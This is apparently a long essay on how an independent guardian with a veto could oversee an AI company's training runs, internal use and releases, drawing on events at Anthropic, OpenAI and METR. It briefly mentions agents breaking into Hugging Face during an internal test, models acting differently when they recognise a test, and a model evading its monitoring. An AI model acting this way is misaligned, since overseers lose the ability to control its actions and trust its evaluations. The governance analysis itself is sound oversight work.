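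Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute about whether it has been crossed, as a case at Anthropic shows. The company's threshold for automated AI research can be met in more than one way, including by AI doubling the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

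METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger requiring a best estimate of two would not have applied, but one requiring only a plausible chance of reaching two would have. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had published a document one day earlier saying that its newest model probably had not met it. Both statements could be true, since one was about a model and the other about a trend, so a guardian's schedule needs to specify which of these its trigger applies to.

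Trustees also need to see the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from trustees who have promised confidentiality.

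OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is looser. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, objects that one of its indicators requires a fivefold acceleration lasting several months, by which time it estimates that about three years' worth of progress would have accumulated. The critique proposes that companies halt when a model can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate. This threshold uses METR's measure, but METR has few tasks long enough to test for it. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Anyone who bases a trigger on an outside test should first check that the test can measure capability at the trigger level.

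Managers can also keep a model below a threshold by testing it badly. A model often performs much better with good tools and instructions, so a hurried test may miss what a determined attacker would find. Anthropic used to specify how much compute testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, but replaced this with a more general requirement in 2024. A guardian could bring back a fixed minimum. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment.

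Finally, the company might rewrite the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's argument was reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But a company can always find a reasonable argument for changing a definition just before it would apply, so the threshold belongs in the guardian's schedule.

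### Approval before training or only before release

If the company needs approval only before release, testers can examine the model before trustees decide. Before training, trustees would have only a plan and some forecasts, and might block a harmless model out of caution. Waiting until release also lets the company experiment freely, and a refusal still keeps the model from the public. Stopping training can also be expensive, because the company usually goes on paying for its computers.

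A guardian with power only over releases has no say over internal development and testing, when a model can already do damage. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow with the models' capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August while the company studied smaller ones.

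Finishing a model also changes the approval decision, because the company has already paid for it, thieves could steal it, and staff want to use what they have built. If the model can do AI research, managers may get most of its value by using it internally to build the next one.

OpenAI's pause shows what trustees could ask for before a large run. A company can train smaller versions first, measure how their behaviour changes with size, and prove that its monitoring works. None of this reveals exactly what the large model will do, so approval to train should not include approval to use or release it. The sample schedule therefore requires the guardian's approval before a large run, before risky internal use and before release. Its compute threshold is high enough that ordinary experiments don't need approval.

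Approval for internal use needs a precise trigger, since staff at an AI company use its models all day. Anthropic's policy offers one by requiring the company's published risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But the policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after the company concludes that a new internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, whereas a guardian would have to consent before the use began.

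Managers could evade a rule on "autonomous" work by assigning one engineer to watch a thousand agents. The sample schedule therefore uses a test that can be checked in logs, which is whether a person reviews most of the work. California law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The guardian could ask for copies of these summaries as further evidence.

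Agents can gain dangerous powers through a series of small changes, none of which looks important enough to report. One team lets an agent run code, another connects it to the internet, and a third gives it a password. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored access one project at a time. Requiring approval for each new permission would send the trustees more requests than they could review, but a trigger based on what an agent can do with all its permissions combined would catch this gradual expansion.

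### Which releases and customers to include

General release is the most familiar reserved matter and one of the hardest to define. California requires a public report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. JD Supra advises companies to define substantial modification in their own policies. A company under a veto should not have that freedom, because it could describe each new model as an update. Ball notes that developers already change their models almost weekly, so trustees cannot approve every change. The sample schedule compares each version with the last one the guardian approved, so ten small updates count together even if none would meet the trigger alone.

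Releasing weights deserves a stricter rule because nobody can take them back. Ball points out that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. He also thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the risks they added, so a guardian could give advance consent for weaker models. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a release. A company that rents computers already stores its weights on somebody else's machines, so the schedule should exempt secure hosting. It should cover selling the weights to a partner or publishing a smaller model that retains most of the original's dangerous abilities. A veto can't prevent theft, so the guardian can only insist on good security before it approves the training run.

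Requiring the trustees' approval to sell to military and police customers raises a question of legitimacy, since unelected trustees could deny an elected government a model it needs for defence. But these customers can kill or imprison people, and public debate about a secret contract is nearly impossible. A rule covering every such customer would also apply to a police force that wants help writing letters. The sample schedule requires approval only when the model will be used to choose targets or suspects, which exempts most office work. A contractor could hide the final user, so the company should require contractors to name the final user and cut off any contractor that lies.

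To define high-risk sectors, drafters can start from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, hiring, education and law enforcement. Most of that list deals with unfair treatment, but the purpose clause suggested for the guardian is about death, serious injury and loss of human control, so the guardian has good reason to review a model that runs a power station but not one that sorts job applications. The company could evade the approval requirement by selling a general model and letting customers adapt it for the power station. Usage records would reveal some of this, but only after it had started.

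Of the steps on the list, entering a new country has the weakest case for needing approval. Opening an office in Norway does not make a model more dangerous, and people in a country without an office may still reach the model through a reseller. A veto over every new country would reduce the company's sales and give the public little protection. The exception is a country whose government could force the company to hand over its model weights. The trustees can use a legal opinion to check for this before the company signs a lease.

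### A narrow list or a broad one

A narrow list is easier to enforce. A judge can decide quickly whether a training run exceeded four times a known figure, and managers can plan around that limit. If the list covered "any step that materially increases risk", the company could never be sure what it was free to do. Trustees would weigh in on every decision, and investors could argue more convincingly that the guardian controlled the business.

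The argument for a broad list is that nobody knows what the next danger will look like. Drafters who wrote compute thresholds before reasoning models arrived did not foresee them. Anthropic said it stopped relying on a fixed set of tests in 2024 partly because such tests might miss emerging risks. The sample schedule omits harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers. If a model proved very good at talking people into violence, the trustees might have no say until the company wanted to release a stronger one. Ball argues that regulators should oversee the whole company, including its research and security practices, because individual models change too quickly. A guardian could do this more easily than a regulator because it already deals with a single company.

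The broad approach is too demanding for part-time trustees, but they need some way to respond to a surprise. One solution is a narrow list with an emergency clause that lets the guardian add a reserved matter for 90 days if two independent experts state in writing that a planned action poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. California's law supplies a definition of catastrophe that a court could apply. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

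That definition would still exclude the model that talks people into violence, unless its behaviour amounted to one of the listed crimes. The drafters could add manipulation to the clause, but that would make the test vaguer. They should also let the guardian use the clause only once for the same action. Otherwise trustees could renew the 90 days indefinitely and turn an emergency power into the broad veto the company had refused them.

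## Taking a request from notice to decision

Suppose the invented company has trained its stronger model with the trustees' permission. The model beats the last approved release on the listed tests, and managers want to sell it to the public. The charter requires the guardian's written consent, but it doesn't specify how long the trustees may take, how many must agree or what the company has to show them. The company and the guardian should settle those rules before the first request, because once a launch is at stake each side will favour whichever rule helps it.

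The timetable below is an illustration, not an existing procedure.

| Day | Step | If somebody is late |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The company gives notice of the planned release | The release waits |
| **15** | The company delivers the evidence file and access to the model | The guardian's deadline moves back by as many days |
| **15–50** | Outsiders test the model, and the trustees question the company | The deadline moves back while the company owes an answer |
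| **60** | The trustees approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | Silence counts as refusal; the trustees may extend once, to day 90 |
| **70** | The guardian gives written reasons | The company can ask a court to order them |
| **30 days after release** | The guardian's staff check the conditions | The company restricts the model until it complies |

If a fourfold increase in compute triggers a review, trustees could receive a new training request every three to six months. If they also took 90 days to review every release, they would soon have several requests open at once, so a reasonable standard is 60 days, with 90 allowed as an exception.

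### Notice and the evidence file

Early notice gives testers time to assign staff, but the model may still change. If the company waits until the product is final, it may already have promised it to customers. The company could give notice early and update it as the model changes, provided it announces no launch date until the trustees decide. If a date were already public, the foundation would look responsible for any delay caused by its further questions.

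The rules could require the evidence file to contain either a fixed list of documents or "all material information". With a list, everyone knows when the file is complete and the guardian's time starts to run, but the list may omit things nobody foresaw. The broader requirement covers these but leads to arguments over what is material. The two work well together, with the listed documents starting the deadline and a named executive signing a statement that the company has left out nothing important. The list should include failed tests, security incidents and any written objections from staff.

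Even an honest file can be incomplete. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI companies, recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the company had filed a request in June, its managers could have truthfully reported no serious incident.

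### Testing and questions

If the company chooses and pays the testers, work can start quickly with people who know its systems, but the company can drop a firm that finds too much. The guardian should therefore hire the testers, who should send their report to the guardian and the company at the same time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a fund that all participating AI companies pay into.

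The guardian and the testers also need to decide what counts as a finished review before it begins. Otherwise managers can call the testing complete when the launch date arrives, or cautious trustees can keep asking for one more experiment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down beforehand what would count as a pass. They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. Neither figure measures safety, since a long review can be done badly, but trustees could see from a widening gap that checking is falling behind.

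A smaller problem is whether the trustees' questions should pause the deadline for their decision. Trustees could delay a release forever without refusing it if every question paused the deadline, but if none did, managers could answer slowly until time ran out. A fair rule gives the company five days to answer and extends the deadline by one day for each day the answer is late.

### What management leaves out

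Everything so far depends on the company's cooperation. Trustees meet a few times a month, while managers see the models every day and decide what goes into the file. Stokel-Walker recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. If directors who could question the chief executive at any time had that complaint, outside trustees should expect to miss more.

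Relying on the company's safety teams would not solve this, because managers can reorganise them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which followed a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI split up its Preparedness team. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team but did not dispute that senior staff in other teams now handled subjects such as biological and cyber risks. TNW also lists earlier safety groups that OpenAI broke up, including Superalignment in May 2024 and its successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. A reorganisation may improve the work, but a guardian that relied on these groups would have had to find new contacts each time.

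The guardian needs a few engineers of its own who can rerun a test, read training logs and notice a missing result. It also needs direct access to outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that the evaluators still cannot stop anything. A guardian with a veto could act on what they find, provided they may speak to it without asking the company first.

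### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for employees to know what they may tell outsiders. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

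OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations.

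Korbak says a manager told him, without details and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. They say she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. METR declined to comment to NPR.

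Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches, and someone there may still have told Korbak that the problem was METR. Without the details, outsiders cannot judge whether the company punished misconduct or candour. The letter also claims that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, which matters whichever side is right. The three ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They believe some of their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

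Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the personnel department had warned him for sending board members a memo about security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays his account and notes that the main official reason for his dismissal was a document he had shared with outside researchers. When employees asked for stronger protection that June, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline is useful for many complaints, but an employee who thinks management is misleading the guardian needs a way to reach the guardian directly.

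The company should promise in every employment contract that staff may tell the guardian anything relevant to a reserved matter, without permission and without breaching confidentiality. In return, the guardian must keep the company's trade secrets confidential. If the company wants to dismiss somebody who contacted the guardian in the past year, it should first give written reasons to an independent employment lawyer. The company could still dismiss someone who had misused information. The countdown to the guardian's deadline should also pause until its staff have interviewed the employee facing dismissal, so that managers cannot use up the guardian's time by removing a witness.

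### Deadlines, votes and appeals

On day 60 the trustees must decide. The charter requires prior written consent, so silence means refusal. If silence meant consent, the company would have some protection against unresponsive trustees, but managers could get approval by sending thousands of pages shortly before the deadline. Treating silence as refusal, however, lets trustees block a model without explaining themselves. The company should be able to ask a court to make them decide within ten days, though not to tell them what to decide. For steps that are easy to reverse, such as a small trial with selected customers, the rules could let silence count as consent.

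Raising or lowering the required majority also has drawbacks. In a hypothetical example, each of five trustees has a 20% chance of misjudging a model, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| **Three of five** | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| **Four of five** | 0.7% | 26% |
| **All five** | 0.03% | 67% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches, where any one station can stop the countdown. But a rocket can usually fly another day at modest cost, whereas an AI company might face a refusal every few months. Three votes should be enough for a release that the company can withdraw, and four for publishing a model's weights. Vacancies should not lower these thresholds, so that two trustees cannot approve a model while the other three seats are empty. A tied vote then fails, so no one needs a casting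 vote like the one Anthropic's earlier charter gave its chief executive.

The arithmetic probably makes all three rules look better than they are, because trustees who read the same incomplete file will tend to make the same mistake. Requiring a higher majority does little to correct it. One engineer who finds the missing test may improve the decision more than an extra vote would.

Some decisions can't wait for a board meeting. Attackers might find a way past the model's safeguards a week after release, and the quickest repair might be a retrained version that is also more capable than the approved one. The company should always be free to shut the model down or restrict it without asking. The chair alone could give emergency approval for the new version, which is fast but places a lot of trust in one person. Requiring approval from both the guardian's head of technical staff and either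 the chair or a deputy is slightly slower and much safer. Their approval should cover only the fix and lapse after 14 days unless the full board confirms it. Otherwise managers will be tempted to describe an ordinary launch as a security update.

If the trustees refuse, the company will want to appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fast right of appeal against an outside supervisor's orders, since supervisors make mistakes too. But an appeal panel with power to approve the model could become the real guardian, and the company would then try to influence who sits on it. A narrower right would let the company return to the trustees with new evidence at any time, and go to court if they ignored evidence or relied on something their purpose forbids them to consider. The court could send the request back for a new decision but could not grant consent itself.

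### What a delay is worth

The trustees may think the model is probably safe but want another 90 days of tests. Whether the tests are worth the wait depends on how much they reduce the chance of harm. Let Δp be that reduction, H the size of the harm, c the cost of each day's delay and d the number of days. Testing pays if

Δp × H > c × d, or equivalently Δp > (c × d) / H.

In an invented example, a 90-day delay costs $50 million a day, or $4.5 billion in total, and the possible harm is $200 billion. To justify the delay, the tests must cut the chance of harm by at least 2.25 percentage points, for example from 5% to 2.75%. The table changes one figure at a time.

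| Case (all figures invented) | Cost per day | Days | Harm | Smallest fall that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | $50 million | 90 | $200 billion | 2.25 points |
| **Cheaper delay** | $10 million | 90 | $200 billion | 0.45 points |
| **Costlier delay** | $100 million | 90 | $200 billion | 4.5 points |
| **Shorter delay** | $50 million | 30 | $200 billion | 0.75 points |
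| **Smaller harm** | $50 million | 90 | $50 billion | 9 points |
| **Larger harm** | $50 million | 90 | $1 trillion | 0.45 points |

Tests cannot remove more danger than the model poses. If the chance of harm without testing is 2%, even perfect tests cannot justify the delay in the starting case. If it is 5% and testing leads the company to prevent half the danger, the chance falls by 2.5 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the delay. Testing that finds a danger nobody can fix helps only if the company then keeps the model off the market.

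A delay can be too long even if its total benefit exceeds its total cost. Suppose the first 30 days of a 90-day delay cut the chance of harm by two percentage points, and the next 60 cut it by only half a point. The full delay brings $5 billion of benefit and costs $4.5 billion. But the first 30 days bring $4 billion of that benefit and cost $1.5 billion, while the last 60 bring $1 billion and cost $3 billion. The trustees should ask for 30 days, then look at the results before asking for more.

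The hardest part is deciding which losses from a delay to count. Under the purpose clause suggested earlier, trustees may consider what the public loses by waiting but not the company's profits. If the $50 million is lost revenue, trustees should replace it with the value users would have gained from the model, minus what those users can get from other products. The public's loss could also exceed the company's, for example if the model speeds up medical research. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, delaying this model may prevent less harm.

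Nobody can measure the chance of such a harm to a quarter of a percentage point. The calculation is still useful because it shows trustees and managers where they disagree. If they agree on the cost but one side thinks testing could cut the risk by three percentage points and the other thinks half a point, they should be arguing about the tests.

### Making a refusal affordable

A company that would run out of money during a delay will put heavy pressure on its trustees. Sharma proposes three tests of whether an AI company's safety commitments would survive commercial pressure.

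- **Explicit authority.** The company specifies who can pause a launch, what evidence triggers the pause, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause has to give their name and reasons before the release.
- **A funded pause.** Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief works out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers, computing bills and staff pay. Sharma calls 90 days a stress test, not a standard for every case.
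- **Consequences for bypassing.** An unauthorised override goes promptly to a board committee, leads to a plan to correct it and carries clear penalties.

Sharma wrote these tests for boards, but a guardian can use them too. A veto share meets most of the first test but does not help with the second. The guardian should therefore ask for the finance chief's 90-day calculation with the evidence file. Trustees would use it to check that the company can withstand a refusal, not to weigh its profits against public safety.

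At the invented cost of $50 million a day, the company would need $4.5 billion to cover a 90-day pause. Some developers could find that easily. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, and its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position could survive the pause, though it would still have to pay many of its bills. A smaller developer might need a reserve or a credit line before it accepted a veto.

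### Written reasons and the decision register

Ten days after the decision, the guardian gives its reasons in writing. Publishing them in full would let outsiders judge the trustees, but could also show attackers where the model is weak. Keeping them secret would protect the company, but the public would have to trust five people it doesn't know. Anthropic's trustees currently tell the public little about individual decisions. They have a closing commentary in the *Public Benefit Report* that Anthropic (2026) publishes about itself.

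*Who Can Say No?* proposes a decision register as a compromise. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later it adds what happened. An outside supervisor reads the full record. The public sees that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The public version withholds the names of employees who objected but names anyone who overrode their warning.

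For the hypothetical model, the managers would write the company's entry in the register and the guardian would add its own. If a safety researcher had warned that the model helped with cyberattacks and a vice president had dismissed the warning, the trustees would see both names before voting. The register should also cover earlier choices, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor, because those choices affect what reaches the trustees.

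Naming people can make them timid, since a trustee who fears blame for a disaster can avoid it by refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want any later review to judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew and did at the time, including whether they answered warnings in writing. They also caution against using the number of refusals as a score, since the number of plans that changed after a challenge is more informative. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea, and they acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not prove that their measures will work. But a register is easy to try, and a company could start one without waiting for a guardian.

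### Checking the conditions

The trustees might approve the model on two conditions: the company must fix a flaw in its cyberattack safeguards before release and limit the model to a million users for the first month. Each condition needs a date, a measurable result and a named person responsible. A vague condition such as "improve monitoring" would leave the trustees and managers arguing about whether the company had complied.

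The guardian's staff should check the safeguard themselves before the consent takes effect. They can check the limit on users only after release, so the trustees have to decide what happens if the company exceeds it. The company should get a few days to correct the fault and have to restrict the model if it doesn't. Automatic withdrawal of consent would make managers careful, but it could cut off a hospital because of a counting error. An executive responsible for a deliberate breach should lose the share awards covered in the employment contract.

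Some questions about a model will remain open even after an honest effort to answer them. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such questions "review debt" when a company carries them into its next model. If testers still cannot explain why the current model sometimes evades its monitoring, the guardian should not start counting toward the deadline on a request to train its successor until the company has explained the behavior or the trustees have accepted the uncertainty in writing.

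## Keeping the guardian independent of management and investors

A guardian can follow every rule on evidence, deadlines and votes and still approve whatever managers want. This is likely if its trustees owe their seats or income to the company, or hope to work there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. Any trustee who would like such a job has a reason not to displease the people who could offer it, though Cuéllar's move does not mean the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee.

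The table lists seven ways in which a company can gain influence over trustees. The safeguards are suggestions for the invented AI company.

| Source of influence | Safeguard | What it costs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Several outside institutions fill one seat each | Searches take longer | New trustees keep coming from the founders' circle |
| **Removal** | One fixed term, with dismissal only for listed misconduct | A poor trustee may stay for years | Trustees who disagree with managers leave early |
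| **Pay** | A fixed salary from the guardian's own account | The guardian cannot reward extra work | The company starts paying for travel or events |
| **Shared board seats** | No trustee is a company director; one observes board meetings without a vote | Trustees have less say while plans are forming | The observer defends managers' plans to the other trustees |
| **Shares and later jobs** | No stake in the company, its suppliers or its rivals, and a two-year hiring ban | Fewer experts will accept the post | A former trustee joins the company or a large investor |
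| **Friendship and reputation** | A log of contacts, and regular meetings without managers | Informal talk becomes less frank | Trustees drop objections after private conversations |
| **Reliance on the company's expertise** | The guardian's own engineers and outside testers | Several million dollars a year | The guardian's written reasons cite only company documents |

### Choosing the trustees

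A company's founders usually choose the first trustees. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first members of its trust. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Trustees can feel loyal to a founder long after the founder has gone. Most Danish enterprise foundations began as gifts from business owners near the end of their working lives. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, suggest that the directors of these foundations see themselves as the founder's heirs, which may explain why they work hard for modest pay. At an AI company, the founder may still be the chief executive. Trustees who saw themselves as the founder's heirs would then be loyal to the person they are supposed to restrain. Founders should therefore choose trustees only once.

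Most Danish foundation boards elect their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do the same, as did the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Self-election keeps investors from filling seats with their allies. However, trustees tend to choose people like themselves, so a board that has grown too friendly with managers will probably stay that way. Anthropic says its trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company a chance to argue against a candidate. A guardian could limit this by accepting only written facts from the company, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest.

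An outside institution can help keep the guardian independent by appointing its trustees. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The academy has its own reputation to protect and little interest in beer sales. But an AI company could offer a university research grants or free computing power, which might lead the university to prefer trustees the company likes. If five institutions each fill one seat, the company has to win over three of them for a majority. Institutions may also pick distinguished people who know nothing about AI, so the guardian should publish the skills it lacks before each appointment.

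Employees know the company's work better than any academy does. Danish law lets them elect a third of the foundation's board, but Hansmann and Thomsen found that employees did so at only 21% of the foundations they studied. At an AI company, employees may lose money when a release is late, so they should elect at most one trustee in five. The companies being guarded should elect none. Letting them elect the guardian's council, as the Purpose Foundation does, suits small firms that want a strict guardian, but a few AI rivals might all want a lenient one.

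### Drawing trustees by lot

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the public more direct control through a perpetual purpose trust that would hold a golden share in an AI company. A committee would govern the trust, made up of either a representative sample of the public, drawn by lot, or people elected by stakeholders. This is one of several ways the paper suggests to spread control over AI without publishing the most capable models.

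They define a golden share as "a nominal share which is able to outvote all other shares". Its holder could choose the whole board, which is more power than a veto gives. The committee would have to find good directors and answer for everything those directors did. A veto share would give the committee a smaller job that suits part-time members better.

A great advantage of choosing trustees by lottery rather than election is that the company cannot befriend them before they are chosen. An election would also require the trust's founders to decide first who counts as a stakeholder, and if users could vote, the company could campaign to them through its own product.

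A committee drawn by lottery from the public would be too small to represent the public reliably if it were small enough to run a guardian. Suppose 30% of the public would approve any model the company offered. If the lottery picks five people, the chance that at least three of them hold this view is 16%. With 25 people, the chance that at least 13 hold it is 2%. People drawn at random would also need help to understand a report on cyberattacks, and whoever briefed them would have a lot of influence.

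Seger and colleagues also suggest a way around this for company oversight boards, and a guardian could borrow it. Officials such as state governors might nominate candidates, and a body drawn by lot would choose the board from these candidates. For a guardian, 25 citizens could interview candidates for a few days and pick one. Laypeople can judge whether somebody is honest and independent more easily than whether a model is safe. The nominators would still have a lot of power, because the citizens could choose only from the people they nominated.

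They also suggest having two or three board members vote as a public poll or citizens' assembly decides. That would work badly for a confidential report on biological weapons, but it might work well for deciding whether the company should sell to the police, where the public's values matter more than technical knowledge.

### How fast a majority can change

Suppose managers gain influence over every new appointment to a guardian with five trustees, so they need three friendly trustees for a majority. If all five terms last one year, managers can have that majority within a year. If terms last five years and one ends each year, managers may have to wait three years.

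If n trustees serve evenly spaced terms of T years, a seat opens every T/n years, and replacing m trustees takes at most m × T/n years. The wait is shorter if a seat is about to open when managers gain influence. With one vacancy a year, replacing three trustees could take just over two years.

| Terms on a five-member body | Longest wait for three new trustees | Large training runs decided in that time, at two a year |
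|---|---|---|
| **One year, for everyone** | 1 year | 2 |
| **Five years, one ending each year** | 3 years | 6 |
| **Ten years, one ending every two years** | 6 years | 12 |

Slow trustee turnover protects a guardian because managers would need to keep up their influence for years, and journalists, courts or the remaining trustees might notice. But it also keeps bad trustees in place for years. If three trustees already approve everything, an honest appointer may need three years to appoint enough others to outvote them. By then, the three could have approved six large training runs.

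Resignations can make trustees turn over much faster than the rules suggest. When Anthropic filed for its listing, two of the four people on its trust had joined since July. The trust's one-year terms are another risk even though the trustees choose their own successors, because three trustees could presumably decline to renew the other two.

Single five-year terms, with one ending each year, would suit the invented company's guardian. Trustees who can't serve again have no reason to please anyone in order to be reappointed, but the guardian would lose an experienced trustee every year. If a trustee resigns, the replacement should serve only the rest of that term, so that vacancies stay evenly spaced.

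### Pay, shares and later jobs

Directors of Danish enterprise foundations receive a fixed fee, which averaged a little over $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample. That was about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and one in ten foundation directors received nothing. The foundation directors were 64 years old on average, so few of them were looking for another job.

Fixed pay makes sense when only part of a job is easy to measure. Economists have long argued that if an employer rewards the measurable part, people neglect the rest. If a company paid trustees a bonus for meeting deadlines, for example, they would gain by deciding quickly, but nobody could pay them for the dangers they would have found by reading more carefully.

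The guardian of an AI company would have to pay its trustees more than the Danish foundations do because they must study several long evidence files a year. If the pay is too low, only the rich and the retired can afford to serve, but if it is very high, trustees may be afraid to lose it. The guardian could set their pay at the salary of a senior judge, so that neither the company nor the trustees decide the amount.

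Trustees should own no shares in the company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's trustees may not hold its stock directly, but a ban limited to direct holdings would miss shares that belong to a trustee's spouse or to an investment fund. The invented company's guardian should extend its ban to those shares and to shares in suppliers and competitors, because a trustee with a stake in a competitor could make money by vetoing a good model.

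The hardest temptation to control is a later job at the company, because the company doesn't have to promise anything. The charter could bar the company and its subsidiaries from employing or paying trustees for two years after their terms end. Younger experts might then turn down the post, since most of the jobs in their field are at a few companies. The guardian could pay departing trustees for part of that time, which would be expensive but better than losing younger candidates.

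### How distant the trustees should be

Trustees who rarely see managers are harder to charm, but they also know less about the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's research on Danish foundations is the closest evidence on how to balance the two. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), an early version of the study, they defined "managerial distance" as the extent to which a foundation's identity is separate from its company's.

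The 2018 version covers 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Each had a foundation with more than half the votes. The researchers gave a company one point for each of these features:

- no more than two people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's board;
- private investors own some of the company's shares;
- some of its shares trade on the stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
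- the foundation and the company have different addresses;
- the foundation has a general charitable purpose.

They treated private and listed outside shares as alternatives, so the highest possible score was five. They then compared each company's score with its return on assets, meaning its yearly profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything it owns.

The average return was 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, while the rest earned 3.8%. After adjustment for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the scale was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies with higher scores were also more likely to replace their chief executive, especially when profits were poor.

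Returns were highest, however, where some people sat on both boards but made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, which usually meant one or two people. Companies that shared no directors with their foundations did worse than average. Hansmann and Thomsen think one or two shared members keep the foundation's board informed without making it dependent.

Profitable companies may find it easier to list their shares or pay for separate offices. To test this, the researchers scored 84 of the companies on how their foundations were organised in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict later scores or profits. This suggests that distance helped cause the higher profits, although 1998 may have been an unusual year for profits.

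The evidence has other weaknesses. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, though the scores changed too little for this to be a strong test. They also could not show clearly which features mattered. After accounting for the other features, they found only a weak statistical link between board separation and profit.

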